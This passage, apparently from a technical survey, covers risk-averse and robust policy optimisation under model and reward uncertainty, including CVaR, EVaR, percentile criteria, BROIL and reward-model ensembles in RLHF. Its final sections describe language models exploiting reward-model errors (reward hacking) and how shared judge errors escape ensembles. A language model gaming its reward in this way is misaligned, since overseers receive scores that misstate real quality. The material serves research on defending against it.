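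This argument holds even if the policy is not optimal. A policy from a rough heuristic also has an average surprise of zero if we report its posterior mean return. CVaR never exceeds the mean, so when λ is above 0, the promised score is at most the mean and the average surprise is zero or positive.

Step 2 depends on the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the result fails if the assumed prior differs from the distribution that produced the true values. A prior that is too flat corrects the estimates too little, so some of the disappointment remains.

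Even with the right prior, we can learn little from an average about how often the return falls below the promised score. In the even case with λ = 0.2, A's promised score is 4.6 and its return is 0.9 higher on average, but the return is below 4.6 half the time. A guarantee of no disappointment on average is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that the return is at least y with probability 95%.

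### Pests, tumours and held-out models

In the pest study, Lobo and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and the worst 30% of the 100 posterior samples, so the worst 30 models carry 65% of the weight and the other 70 carry 35%. They compared the exact soft-robust policy with the nominal policy and a robust policy based on credible regions. The credible-region policy was more robust than the nominal one, but it lowered the mean return and still left a long tail of bad outcomes.

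Lobo and colleagues also varied λ and plotted mean return against CVaR. The exact program and SRVI both achieved better combinations of the two than credible regions or RSVF. The latter two methods have no setting for this trade-off, so the researchers imitated one by shrinking the methods' uncertainty sets.

A CVaR over the worst 30% of models supports a guarantee at only 70% confidence. The study also scored the policies on the same 100 samples it had used to compute them. This reintroduces the optimiser's curse, because the theorem above applies to the full posterior, which 100 samples only approximate. With more than 10³⁵ policies to choose from, the one with the best tail on these samples probably scored well partly by luck.

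The cancer study's simulator represents a tumour with four numbers, and each month the policy decides whether to give chemotherapy. Lobo and colleagues fitted a Bayesian regression to 600 transitions from 20 simulated treatment histories. They trained the policies on one set of models sampled from the posterior and tested them on another. One set had 100 models and the other had 50, but the main text and the appendix differ on which was which. The tail was the worst 10% of models.

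On the training models, a larger λ gave a higher CVaR and a smaller λ a higher mean, as intended. This pattern did not quite hold on the test models, and Lobo and colleagues attribute this to generalisation error. The tail of 50 models contains only five, so a few unusual samples can reverse the order of two policies. SRVI still beat two neural-network methods, one that optimised an average over models and one that optimised the worst case, but only for suitable values of λ, which a user would have to choose before seeing the test results.

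Two further tests had similar results. In an inventory problem with unknown demand, SRVI had about the same mean return as RSVF and a better tail at λ = 1. In RiverSwim, SRVI's tail return was highest at λ = 0.75. An exact solution scored on the full posterior would have the highest tail return at λ = 1, so either the approximation or the limited number of samples must have caused the difference.

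Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, adjust the policy's parameters directly, without the integer program or the rectangular set. At each step, their method finds the sampled models in which the current policy does worst and changes the policy to do better in those. For a fixed posterior, they prove only that the method approaches a stationary point, a policy that small changes no longer improve but that may not be the best one.

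They tested it on Frozen Lake, a small standard navigation problem, with 50 independent datasets of each size. The table shows the average cost in the true environment, so lower is better.

| Objective | 5 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the posterior | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| Worst half of models | 33.10 | 32.76 |
| Worst tenth of models | 32.85 | 32.74 |
| Single fitted model | 37.06 | 33.34 |
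| KL ball, best of three radii | 35.22 | 32.86 |
| Best possible | 32.50 | 32.50 |

With five observations, using the posterior instead of a single fitted model removed most of the avoidable cost. The tail objectives even had a lower average cost than the mean objective. If the method solved each problem exactly, the mean objective would have the lowest possible cost averaged over true models drawn from the prior. But this experiment used only one true environment, where caution happened to reduce cost, and the method may also not have found the optimum.

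### What a CVaR value guarantees

If the posterior is right, a policy's CVaR is a valid return guarantee at confidence 1 − δ, because it never exceeds VaR. This holds for any policy, however we found it.

The combined score has no such guarantee when λ is below 1, as we saw with the 4.6 for policy A. Someone who optimises the combined score should report the policy's CVaR as y and give the mean separately.

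The CVaR gives a lower y than necessary, such as 2.8 instead of 10 for A in the rare case. The gap is smaller when returns vary smoothly. If returns are normally distributed across models, the CVaR at δ = 0.05 is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, and the return exceeds it with probability 98%. The 5% quantile is only 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. Averaging over the worst 12.5% of models instead would match that quantile, but the 95% confidence would then depend on the returns being normally distributed.

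### Adding chance within a model

All these scores average over chance within each model, so they do not protect the owner of a single machine against bad luck. Guarding against bad luck in one estimated model is also not enough. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) illustrates this with an offline driving experiment. An agent that minimised the CVaR of its cost in the best-fitting model was unsafe until the data contained enough observations of a hazard. An agent that used a set of plausible models avoided the shortcut through the hazard from the start.

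Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, apply one risk measure to the realised return, so that it covers both sources of uncertainty. Their basic tool is the entropic risk measure,

ERM_β[X] = −β log E[exp(−X/β)],

where a smaller β means more caution. This is the formula that appeared earlier for penalising unlikely models. Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, chooses the best β for a given tail fraction:

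EVaR_δ[X] = max over β > 0 of ( ERM_β[X] − β log(1/δ) ).

EVaR has the same form as the dual of a KL ball with radius log(1/δ), which is about 3 for δ = 0.05. EVaR is never above CVaR, so it is at least as cautious. For the returns of A in the rare case, EVaR is about 1.26, less than half the CVaR.

The entropic measure suits dynamic programming because applying it in stages gives the same result as applying it once. Discounting is the difficulty. Rewards t steps ahead count for only γᵗ as much, so the same relative spread in them is less of a risk. Hau and colleagues handle this by letting β grow over time:

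vₜ(s) = max over a of ERM_{β/γᵗ}[ r(s, a) + γ vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

The best policy is deterministic but time-dependent, and it becomes less cautious as the run goes on. After ten steps with γ = 0.9, β is nearly three times its initial value. For EVaR, the algorithm solves this problem for a grid of β values and keeps the best policy. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) developed the same approach for ordinary risk-averse problems.

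RASR assumes dynamic uncertainty, in which the model is drawn independently at every step. Hau and colleagues prove that the problem then reduces to a risk-averse one in the mean posterior model, so the spread of the posterior around its mean has no effect. This can be dangerous if the model is actually fixed. Suppose the earlier fault, which gives a reward of −1 per step and persists with probability p, has p = 1 with probability 0.06 and p = 0 otherwise. When p is redrawn at every step, the fault rarely lasts beyond two steps, and EVaR at δ = 0.05 is about −2.3. But if p is fixed, the realised return is −10 with probability 6%, so −2.3 is not a valid bound at 95% confidence.

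Hau and colleagues compared RASR with seven other methods by the EVaR of the realised return at δ = 0.01. RASR scored highest on population control and inventory and tied for first on RiverSwim. It scored 50 on RiverSwim and 294 on inventory, while SRVI scored 34 and 280. However, RASR is designed to maximise this measure, and the experiments redrew the model at every step, as RASR assumes. SRVI is designed for the tail of expected returns.

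## Optimising a return quantile directly

After optimising a worst case or a mix of mean and tail, the user still has to work out what return y the policy can guarantee. The percentile criterion maximises y directly by choosing the policy whose returns have the highest δ quantile under the posterior. The optimal y is therefore a Bayesian return guarantee, and no policy has a higher one at the same confidence. Delage and Mannor (2007) proposed the criterion for MDPs with uncertain parameters in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*. An approximate solution still gives a valid guarantee if its y is no higher than the true quantile of its policy's returns.

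### Gaussian rewards are easy and uncertain transitions are hard

In their 2010 paper, Delage and Mannor showed that the difficulty depends on what is uncertain. Suppose that we know the transitions, and that the unknown rewards are jointly normal with means μ and covariance matrix C. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of u(s, a) r(s, a), so it is also normal, and its δ quantile is

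Σ u(s, a) μ(s, a) − z √(uᵀCu),

with z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The visit counts u have to satisfy only linear constraints, and for δ below one half the expression is concave in u. The problem is therefore a second-order cone program, a type that standard solvers handle efficiently.

In Delage and Mannor's machine-replacement problem, a machine ages through 50 states, and the uncertain costs in the last state are like those in Yu and Xu's test. For a single decision in that state, with independent costs, the formula gives:

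| Choice in the last state | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 100 | 28.3 | 165.8 |
| Repair | 130 | 4.5 | 140.4 |
| Repair with probability 0.9 | 127 | 4.9 | 138.4 |

Repairing is better than running once the required confidence exceeds about 90%. Randomising between the two is slightly better still, because the errors in the two cost estimates partly cancel in the expected cost.

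When the transitions are uncertain, the return depends on products of unknown probabilities over many steps, and optimising its quantile is NP-hard. This holds even with two equally likely models, because the quantile at δ = 0.05 is then the lower of the two returns.

For independent Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor approximate the return by expanding it around the mean model in powers of the error in the transition probabilities. The first-order term averages to zero, and the second-order term depends on the posterior variances. They then choose the policy with the highest approximate mean, an objective that does not contain δ. If the log has at least M observations of every action in every state, a policy's returns spread over a range proportional to 1/√M, so its mean and quantile differ by about that much. The policy with the best mean therefore has a quantile within a similar distance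 of the best quantile.

The approximation can be poor when there is little data. For policy A in the even case, the return in the mean model is 1.82 and the second-order term raises the estimate to 3.04, but the true mean is 5.5. The method also gives no lower bound on the return.

Exact methods exist for small problems. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, 2019) use mixed-integer programs and heuristics to optimise the value at risk of expected performance, and apply them to disaster relief. Steimle et al. (*Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, 2021) note that integer programs for a related problem, in which there are many possible models, had been limited to small instances.

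### Shaping the uncertainty set to the values

For larger problems, Behzadian and colleagues return to robust MDPs but change the shape of the uncertainty set. They measure a set by its span, the difference between the highest and lowest average next-state value that its distributions can produce. If the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust value falls short of the best possible y by at most

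(largest span over all states and actions)/(1 − γ).

In the earlier example with next-state values of 10, 6 and 1, an L1 ball of radius 0.4 allows averages from 4.4 to 8.0, a span of 3.6. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the shortfall would be 36, which is too loose to report. The bound still helps in choosing between sets, because it shows that a set's volume matters less than its width in the direction of the values.

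Behzadian and colleagues therefore use a weighted ball, Σ w(s′) |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ψ, where a larger weight leaves less room for that next state's probability to move. With the weights scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the span is smallest, according to a simple upper bound, when w(s′) is proportional to |u(s′) − λ|. Here u(s′) is the value of landing in s′, and λ is a central value such as the midpoint of the range. In the example, λ is 5.5, so the middling state gets one ninth of the weight of the other two. For a ball that limits the largest single deviation instead of the sum, the best weights follow the cube root of the same distance. (The published algorithm attaches these two formulas to the opposite norms, but the paper's own derivation for the L1 ball gives the assignment here.)

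The procedure has four steps:

1. Solve the nominal model to get approximate values.
2. Find the credible-region radius of each unweighted ball.
3. Compute the weights from the values.
4. Find the radius again with these weights, so that the guarantee still holds, and solve the robust MDP.

Behzadian and colleagues tested the method on five problems with δ = 0.05. The table shows how far y fell below the best nominal return, as a fraction of the size of that return. Both kinds of ball use the L1 distance.

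| Problem | Bayesian, uniform | Bayesian, weighted | Frequentist, uniform | Frequentist, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The weights reduced the shortfall by an average factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian tests and 1.6 in the frequentist ones. Some guarantees remained weak. In the inventory problem, even the weighted Bayesian set guaranteed only a tenth of the nominal return. The frequentist proof also requires weights that do not depend on the data used to set the radius, so a user with a small log would have to split it and use a separate part for each.

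The guarantees in a small example from the same paper can be checked exactly. One action leads to three final states with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1. At 80% confidence, Behzadian and colleagues report a guarantee of −0.06 with an unweighted ball and 0.16 with a weighted one. The return is 0.25 − 1.25q, where q is the probability of the bad state. Since q is below 0.077 with posterior probability 80%, the best valid guarantee is 0.153. The reported 0.16 is slightly higher, probably because of sampling error.

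### Taking the quantile at every Bellman step

The 2024 paper by Lobo and colleagues removes the set altogether. It replaces the minimum in the robust Bellman equation with a quantile over the posterior:

v(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ Σ P(s, a, s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ], summing over s′.

For each state and action, the update computes the sum in each of M sampled models and takes the α quantile of the results. It then chooses the action with the highest quantile in each state. Like the robust update, it is a contraction. The number of operations per round is proportional to S²AM.

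To get a guarantee at confidence 1 − δ, Lobo and colleagues set α = δ/S. The proof is like the one for RSVF, but it divides δ only among the state-action pairs the policy uses. In the pest problem, α is about 1 in 1,020, compared with 1 in 5,100 for RSVF.

If the posterior for each distribution is normal, the quantile has a formula:

mean of the sum − z_α × its posterior standard deviation,

where z_α is 1.645 for α = 0.05 and about 3.1 for the pest problem's α. The formula shows how much a credible region wastes. With plenty of data, the quantile update is equivalent to a robust one with an ellipsoid of radius z_α, whatever the number of states. A credible region has to reach further in at least one direction, by a factor of √χ²/z_α, where χ² is the 1 − α quantile of a chi-square distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. For 51 states, the factor is 5 at α = 0.05 and 3 at α = 0.001. The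 smaller ellipsoid has almost no chance of containing the true distribution, but the guarantee does not require that it does.

Lobo and colleagues also bound the distance between their y and the best possible one. It is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest gap, over states and actions, between a high and a low posterior quantile of the one-step sum. The low quantile is at level δ/S and the high one at 1 − (1 − δ)/S. With N observations and a normal posterior, the distance is at most about

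2 z_α σ / ((1 − γ)√N),

where σ/√N is the largest posterior standard deviation of a one-step sum. The distance shrinks to zero as data accumulate. For the pest problem with γ = 0.9, however, the bound is 62 of these standard deviations.

The experiments compared policies by the 5% quantile of their returns on held-out models from the posterior. The two population problems differ in the number of posterior samples.

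| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile update | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Quantile update, normal formula | 67.3 | 452.8 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| Credible region, uniform L1 | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

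The quantile update improved the population policies most. On RiverSwim, its lead over the credible regions is well within the 95% interval of ±5.1. With δ = 0.3, the soft-robust method did better on RiverSwim and the larger population problem, which Lobo and colleagues attribute to its focus on the mean. These figures measure policy quality, whereas the table from Behzadian and colleagues lists the y that each method would report. A policy can have a good 5% quantile even if the method that found it reports a much lower bound.

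To estimate the quantile within ε, Lobo and colleagues also need a number of samples proportional to 1/(η²ε²), where η is the probability density at the quantile. This density is usually low far into the tail, so quantiles there need more samples. On the Dirichlet example above, they report a guarantee of 0.17 at 80% confidence, but the posterior probability of earning at least that much is only 73%.

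### What the step-by-step quantile still gives away

Lobo and colleagues say the main limitation of their update is that it ignores correlations between the transitions of different states. In the two-stage project with success probabilities θ and 1 − θ, suppose θ is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. With δ = 0.05 split equally between the stages, each stage's quantile is 0.405. The update therefore computes a value of 0.81, although the return is 1 for every θ.

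The bound is also too low when errors are independent across stages. If the expected rewards of ten stages have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, their total is at least its mean minus 5.2σ with probability 95%. The step-by-step method subtracts 2.58σ for each stage, or 25.8σ in total, which is about five times as much.

Dividing δ by the number of states can change which policy the user chooses. In the rare case, policy A has only one uncertain transition, so no division is necessary, and the update with α = 0.05 gives A its exact quantile of 10. But S in the rule α = δ/S includes every state, even the terminal one. With two states, α is 0.025, below the 4% probability that p = 0. The update then gives A a value of 1, and the user chooses B.

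Using α = δ everywhere would be a mistake. In the earlier ten-stage project, each stage had a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that made it fail. Taking a 5% quantile at each stage leaves out that risk every time and gives the project a value of 1, although the project returns 1 with probability only 90.4%. With α = 0.005, the value is 0, which is also the correct 5% quantile of the return. A user could safely divide δ among only the states with uncertain transitions, but that division is still needed unless something is known about how those states' errors are related.

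### The four per cent of models that the promise does not cover

In the rare case, the percentile criterion at 95% confidence selects policy A, with a promised return of 10. The return of 1 in the other 4% of models does not affect the choice, and even a loss of a million in those models would not change it.

The mean return does not affect the choice either. Suppose one policy returns 4.1 in every model, while another returns 4 in 6% of models and 100 in the rest. The criterion selects the first because its quantile is higher by 0.1.

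A small change in the prior can also change the result greatly. If the probability of p = 0 were 0.06 instead of 0.04, A's quantile would fall from 10 to 1, and the choice would switch to B.

Optimising on a limited number of samples adds to the risk. A policy can fail in any five of 100 sampled models without lowering its 5% quantile, so the pest policy with the best score may well fail in more than 5% of new samples.

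The argument for the criterion is that it optimises what the owner asked for. If the prior is right, policy A returns at least 10 with probability 95%. The alternatives promise much less because they also cover the remaining models. Maximising CVaR at the same δ, for example, selects B and promises only 4. An owner who could not survive a return of 1 should not have accepted a 4% chance of it, and the quantile criterion would have selected B if the owner had asked for 97% confidence.

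This is a good defence of the promise, but a weaker defence of choosing a policy by the criterion alone, because most owners care how bad the excluded models are. Once we have the list of returns, reporting several quantiles takes almost no extra work. A earns at least 10 with probability 96% and at least 1 with certainty, while B earns 4 with certainty. With all three numbers, an owner can decide whether the remaining 4% matters.

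### Quantiles of realised return in a known model

Other papers on "quantile" or "VaR" MDPs often assume that the model is known and take the quantile of the realised return. This can differ widely from the quantile of expected return across models. For the earlier machine with a known survival probability of 0.9, the quantile across models is 5.26 at every confidence level, but the 5% quantile of the realised return is 1.

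Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, maximise the second quantity by repeatedly minimising the probability of missing a target:

1. Compute the δ quantile λ of the current policy's total reward.
2. Find the policy with the lowest probability of earning λ or less.
3. If that probability is below δ, the new policy has a higher quantile, so return to step 1 with it. Otherwise the current policy is optimal.

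When the horizon is fixed, step 2 is an ordinary MDP once the state includes the amount still needed to reach the target. For the long-run quantile of per-step reward, step 2 is an average-reward MDP with a penalty of 1 whenever the reward is λ or less. Xia and Pan prove that both versions reach a global optimum, and they found their method more efficient than an earlier value-iteration algorithm.

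In *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2025) developed a model-free method for optimising a quantile of the discounted realised return. Xia and Pan note that the method has a proof of global convergence. A working draft by Chen, Delage and Wang, *Dynamic Programming for Value-at-Risk Markov Decision Processes in Continuous Spaces*, addresses continuous spaces.

Adding the remaining target to the state works because the agent sees its rewards and knows the probabilities of future outcomes. When one unknown model applies throughout, the agent does not know those probabilities, and the same error affects every step.

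Applying these methods to the mean model therefore doesn't guarantee a return. In the rare case, the mean of p is 0.96 and the 5% quantile of A's realised return in the mean model is 1.9, but A earns either 10 or 1 under the two actual models. The mean model's quantile can also be too high. For the earlier fault with a 6% chance of never clearing, it is −1.9, while the owner faces a 6% chance of a return of −10.

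## When the reward is what is uncertain

In most of the problems so far, the transition probabilities were unknown, but sometimes the goal is unknown instead. A household robot may have an exact model of how it moves but only a few demonstrations of what its owner wants. Developers of language models face a similar problem when they infer what makes a good answer from people's choices between pairs of answers. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Many reward functions usually fit the same data, so the result is again a list of candidates with probabilities. Uncertainty about rewards is much easier to optimise over than uncertainty about transitions.

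### Why the problem becomes linear

When the transitions are known, a policy's discounted visit counts u(s, a) are the same under every candidate reward r. Its return ρ(π, r) is the sum of u(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in r. The policy's mean return over the candidates therefore equals its return under the average reward, even if one reward function holds throughout. When the transitions were uncertain, averaging the transitions in the same way gave policy A a value of 1.82 instead of 5.5.

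We can also optimise over the visit counts directly. They have to satisfy one linear equation per state: the visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that flow in. Any non-negative solution belongs to a stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by all visits to s. For candidates rᵢ with probabilities fᵢ, the weighted score of mean and CVaR from earlier becomes

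maximise (1 − λ) Σ fᵢ ρᵢ + λ ( b − Σ fᵢ zᵢ / δ ), with ρᵢ = Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a),

subject to the equations for u, zᵢ ≥ b − ρᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. Unlike the version with uncertain transitions, it needs no integer variables.

Maximising the worst-case return over a finite list of rewards is also a linear program, and Grand-Clément notes that it requires no rectangularity. The best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state. The percentile criterion remains NP-hard in general, though not for normally distributed rewards.

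### Three candidate rewards

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a rug or go around it. The demonstrations leave three possibilities: the owner cares about the rug, cares about speed, or cares little about either.

| | Neither matters much | Rug matters | Speed matters | Mean | CVaR, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Cross the rug | 10 | 0 | 9 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Go around | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
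| Cross with probability 0.4 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The robot should always cross if λ is below 1/9, and cross with probability 0.4 if λ is higher. Going around every time is not optimal for any λ. The mixed policy has an expected return of at least 4.8 under every candidate.

These numbers depend on the three candidates sharing a common scale, which we cannot infer from optimal behaviour. If we double all the rewards in the "rug matters" column, that owner still prefers the same route. But the mean return of going around rises to 8.4, above the 7.8 for crossing, so the choice under λ = 0 changes. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by giving every candidate's weight vector a length of 1. A statement such as "the return is at least 4.8" then means little to the owner unless the units correspond to money or another known quantity.

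### Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced this linear program for inferred rewards. Their method, BROIL, starts from a posterior over reward functions. To compute the posterior, they assume that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking a. A larger c means more trust that the demonstrator acts optimally. (In their papers λ is the weight on the mean. Here it remains the weight on CVaR.)

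BROIL can score a policy by its return or by its advantage over the demonstrator, ρ(π, r) − ρ(π_E, r), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The second score, called baseline regret, is also linear in r. It supports a different guarantee, that the policy's return exceeds the demonstrator's by at least y, which can hold even if both returns are very low.

The two versions behave differently in a grid world where the costs of white and red cells are unknown and the only demonstration stays on white cells. With all the weight on the worst 5% of 2,000 posterior samples, the return version takes a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells may be costly too and a long detour crosses many of them. The regret version avoids red cells entirely. It compares the robot with the demonstrator, who also crosses white cells, so a high white-cell cost matters less than a high red-cell cost, which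 only the robot would incur.

Brown and colleagues also tested a machine-replacement problem with four states, using a prior over costs and no demonstrations. Doing nothing had a low expected cost but a long tail of high costs that grew as the machine aged. The policy optimized for mean reward never replaced parts, while the one optimized for the worst 1% of samples always replaced them in the last state and did so with some probability in the two states before it. This second policy had much better returns in the worst cases and a slightly lower mean return.

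The linear program is fast. It took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states. Sampling the posterior is usually slower, because each proposed reward function requires solving an MDP.

### Guarding against rewards that the data rule out

Before BROIL, most robust methods for imitation took the worst case over all reward functions in a set, even those that explained the demonstrations poorly. Suppose further demonstrations change the robot's probabilities to 0.79, 0.2 and 0.01, so that speed almost certainly does not matter. The max-min policy still crosses the rug on 40% of trips, to protect against a reward function with a probability of 1%. Its CVaR at δ = 0.2 is still 4.8, while always going around now has a CVaR of 7.7 and returns 8 with probability 99%.

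In the grid world, Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL, a max-min method by Syed and colleagues. LPAL's adversary penalises whichever feature the policy visits more or less often than the demonstrator did, so LPAL copied the demonstrator's visit counts. This made its policy so random that it often took a long time to reach the exit. BROIL had a better mean and tail. But they scored both methods on the posterior that BROIL optimises, so the result confirms that the program works but not that the posterior is right.

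### BROIL for continuous problems

Linear programs need a finite list of states and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same runs under every candidate reward, which gives an estimated return ρᵢ for each.
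3. Find the threshold b that maximises the CVaR formula. Only the values ρᵢ need checking.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its return, giving candidate i the weight fᵢ(1 − λ), plus fᵢλ/δ if ρᵢ is at most b.

The method needs no more runs than ordinary policy-gradient learning, because the candidate reward functions differ only in how they score a run. Training can become unstable when nearly all the weight is on CVaR. In a navigation task, the policy trained only on CVaR had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than one trained with a weight of 0.2 on the mean.

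Javed and colleagues then inferred rewards from a few preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border. In Reacher, a robot arm should reach a target, but no demonstration shows whether a certain region is harmful.

| Task and measure | Single fitted reward | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot, trash collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
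| TrashBot, steps in grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher, steps in unknown region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher, steps at target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, the mean reward was about as high for being in the white area as for collecting trash, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many candidate rewards gave the white area a negative weight, so PG-BROIL had to collect trash to do well under those too. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the five other methods scored at most 1.7.

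The results depend on λ. The reported weight on CVaR was 0.2 for TrashBot, 0.85 for Reacher and 0.7 for Boxing. Javed and colleagues chose the best value for TrashBot and Boxing after seeing the results, which a user who doesn't know the reward could not do.

### Bounds on policy loss

A user may also want to know how far a given policy falls short of the best one. Its policy loss under a reward r is the highest return any policy can achieve under r, minus the policy's own return. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound this loss from demonstrations:

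1. Sample N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Solve the MDP for each one and compute the policy's loss.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss in position Nq + 1.645 √(Nq(1 − q)) − ½, rounded up, where q is the chosen quantile, such as 0.95.

With 2,000 samples and q = 0.95, the bound is the 1,916th smallest loss instead of the 1,900th. Moving up 16 places gives 95% confidence that the sampled value is no lower than the posterior's true 95% quantile. This confidence covers only sampling error and assumes independent samples, but the usual sampling method produces correlated ones.

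Brown and Niekum compared their bounds on 200 random grid worlds with an earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which uses no posterior. The table shows how far each bound exceeded the true loss on average.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | How often valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior quantile, q = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Posterior quantile, q = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
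| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

In these grids, no policy can lose more than 10, so the earlier bound rules out no possible loss. That bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 95% quantile computed from one.

A driving experiment compares the posterior quantile with a worst-case bound over all rewards of a fixed size. In the single demonstration, the car avoided collisions and changed lanes at random.

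| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound on loss | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because the adversary can pick a reward that depends only on lane use, and the safe driver's lane use differs most from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's careful driving makes such a reward very unlikely, but the worst-case bound doesn't account for how likely a reward is.

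The posterior bound relies on the assumed model of the demonstrator. When 20% of the demonstrated actions were random, values of c up to 10 still gave reliable bounds. With c = 50, the bound often fell below the true loss because the method treated the demonstrator's mistakes as evidence about the reward.

### Several reward models for one language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The transitions are known, because each chosen word is added to the text. But the language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that the score under the trained reward model diverges from the score under a stronger one as optimisation continues.

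Ensembles of reward models were an early defence. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the models' scores for an answer: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They found that the last two, which are more cautious, reduced exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that year that ensembles reduce exploitation but do not eliminate it.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from the entropic risk measure ERM_β, applied to the reward models' scores for a single answer. ERM_β approaches the mean score as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

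Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 4 and two score it 0. The mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β = 1, ERM_β is 1.54 and the variance rule gives 1.92. With β = 0.25, ERM_β is 0.40 and the variance rule gives −1.92. That last value is below every score in the ensemble, so no weighted average of the scores can produce it.

All these rules combine scores separately for each answer, so the worst case for each answer can come from a different reward model. This causes the same excess caution as rectangular sets. In the rug example, the lowest reward is 0 for crossing and 2 for going around, so the answer-by-answer minimum selects going around, with a value of 2. The mixed policy returns at least 4.8 under any single candidate.

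Other recent work applies caution at different stages:

- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) generates several answers, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score and picks the best. The penalty is meant to be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.
- *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) deals with methods that skip the separate reward model. It trains several policies, works out the reward that each one implies, and uses the lowest.
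- *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) starts from the worst reward model in a set around the learned one, but argues that the worst-case value is not always the right benchmark and turns to regret. Regret ignores reward models that simply give every answer a low score, where no policy could do better.

"Risk-averse RLHF" usually refers to methods that address variation among sampled answers, not uncertainty about the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as maximising the average score of the worst fraction of sampled answers under one reward model. This protects against unlucky answers, but if the reward model is wrong, the method improves the wrong tail.

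### When every candidate shares the same error

Suppose the route around the rug crosses a wet floor that lowers its true return by 6, and all three candidate rewards for the robot leave this out. The mixed policy takes that route on 60% of trips, so its true return is 1.2, but the calculation still gives 4.8 under every candidate. No choice of λ or δ would reveal the omission. PG-BROIL avoided the white area in TrashBot only because some candidate rewards gave it a negative weight.

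Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem for reward models and language models that act as judges. They split each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part private to that judge. Averaging J judges divides the variance of the private part by J but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between judges measures only the private part. Taking the lowest score does not remove the shared error either, because if every score is 3 too high, so is the lowest one. They prove that the shared error can never be identified from the scores alone, since the same scores would result if the answers were that much better.

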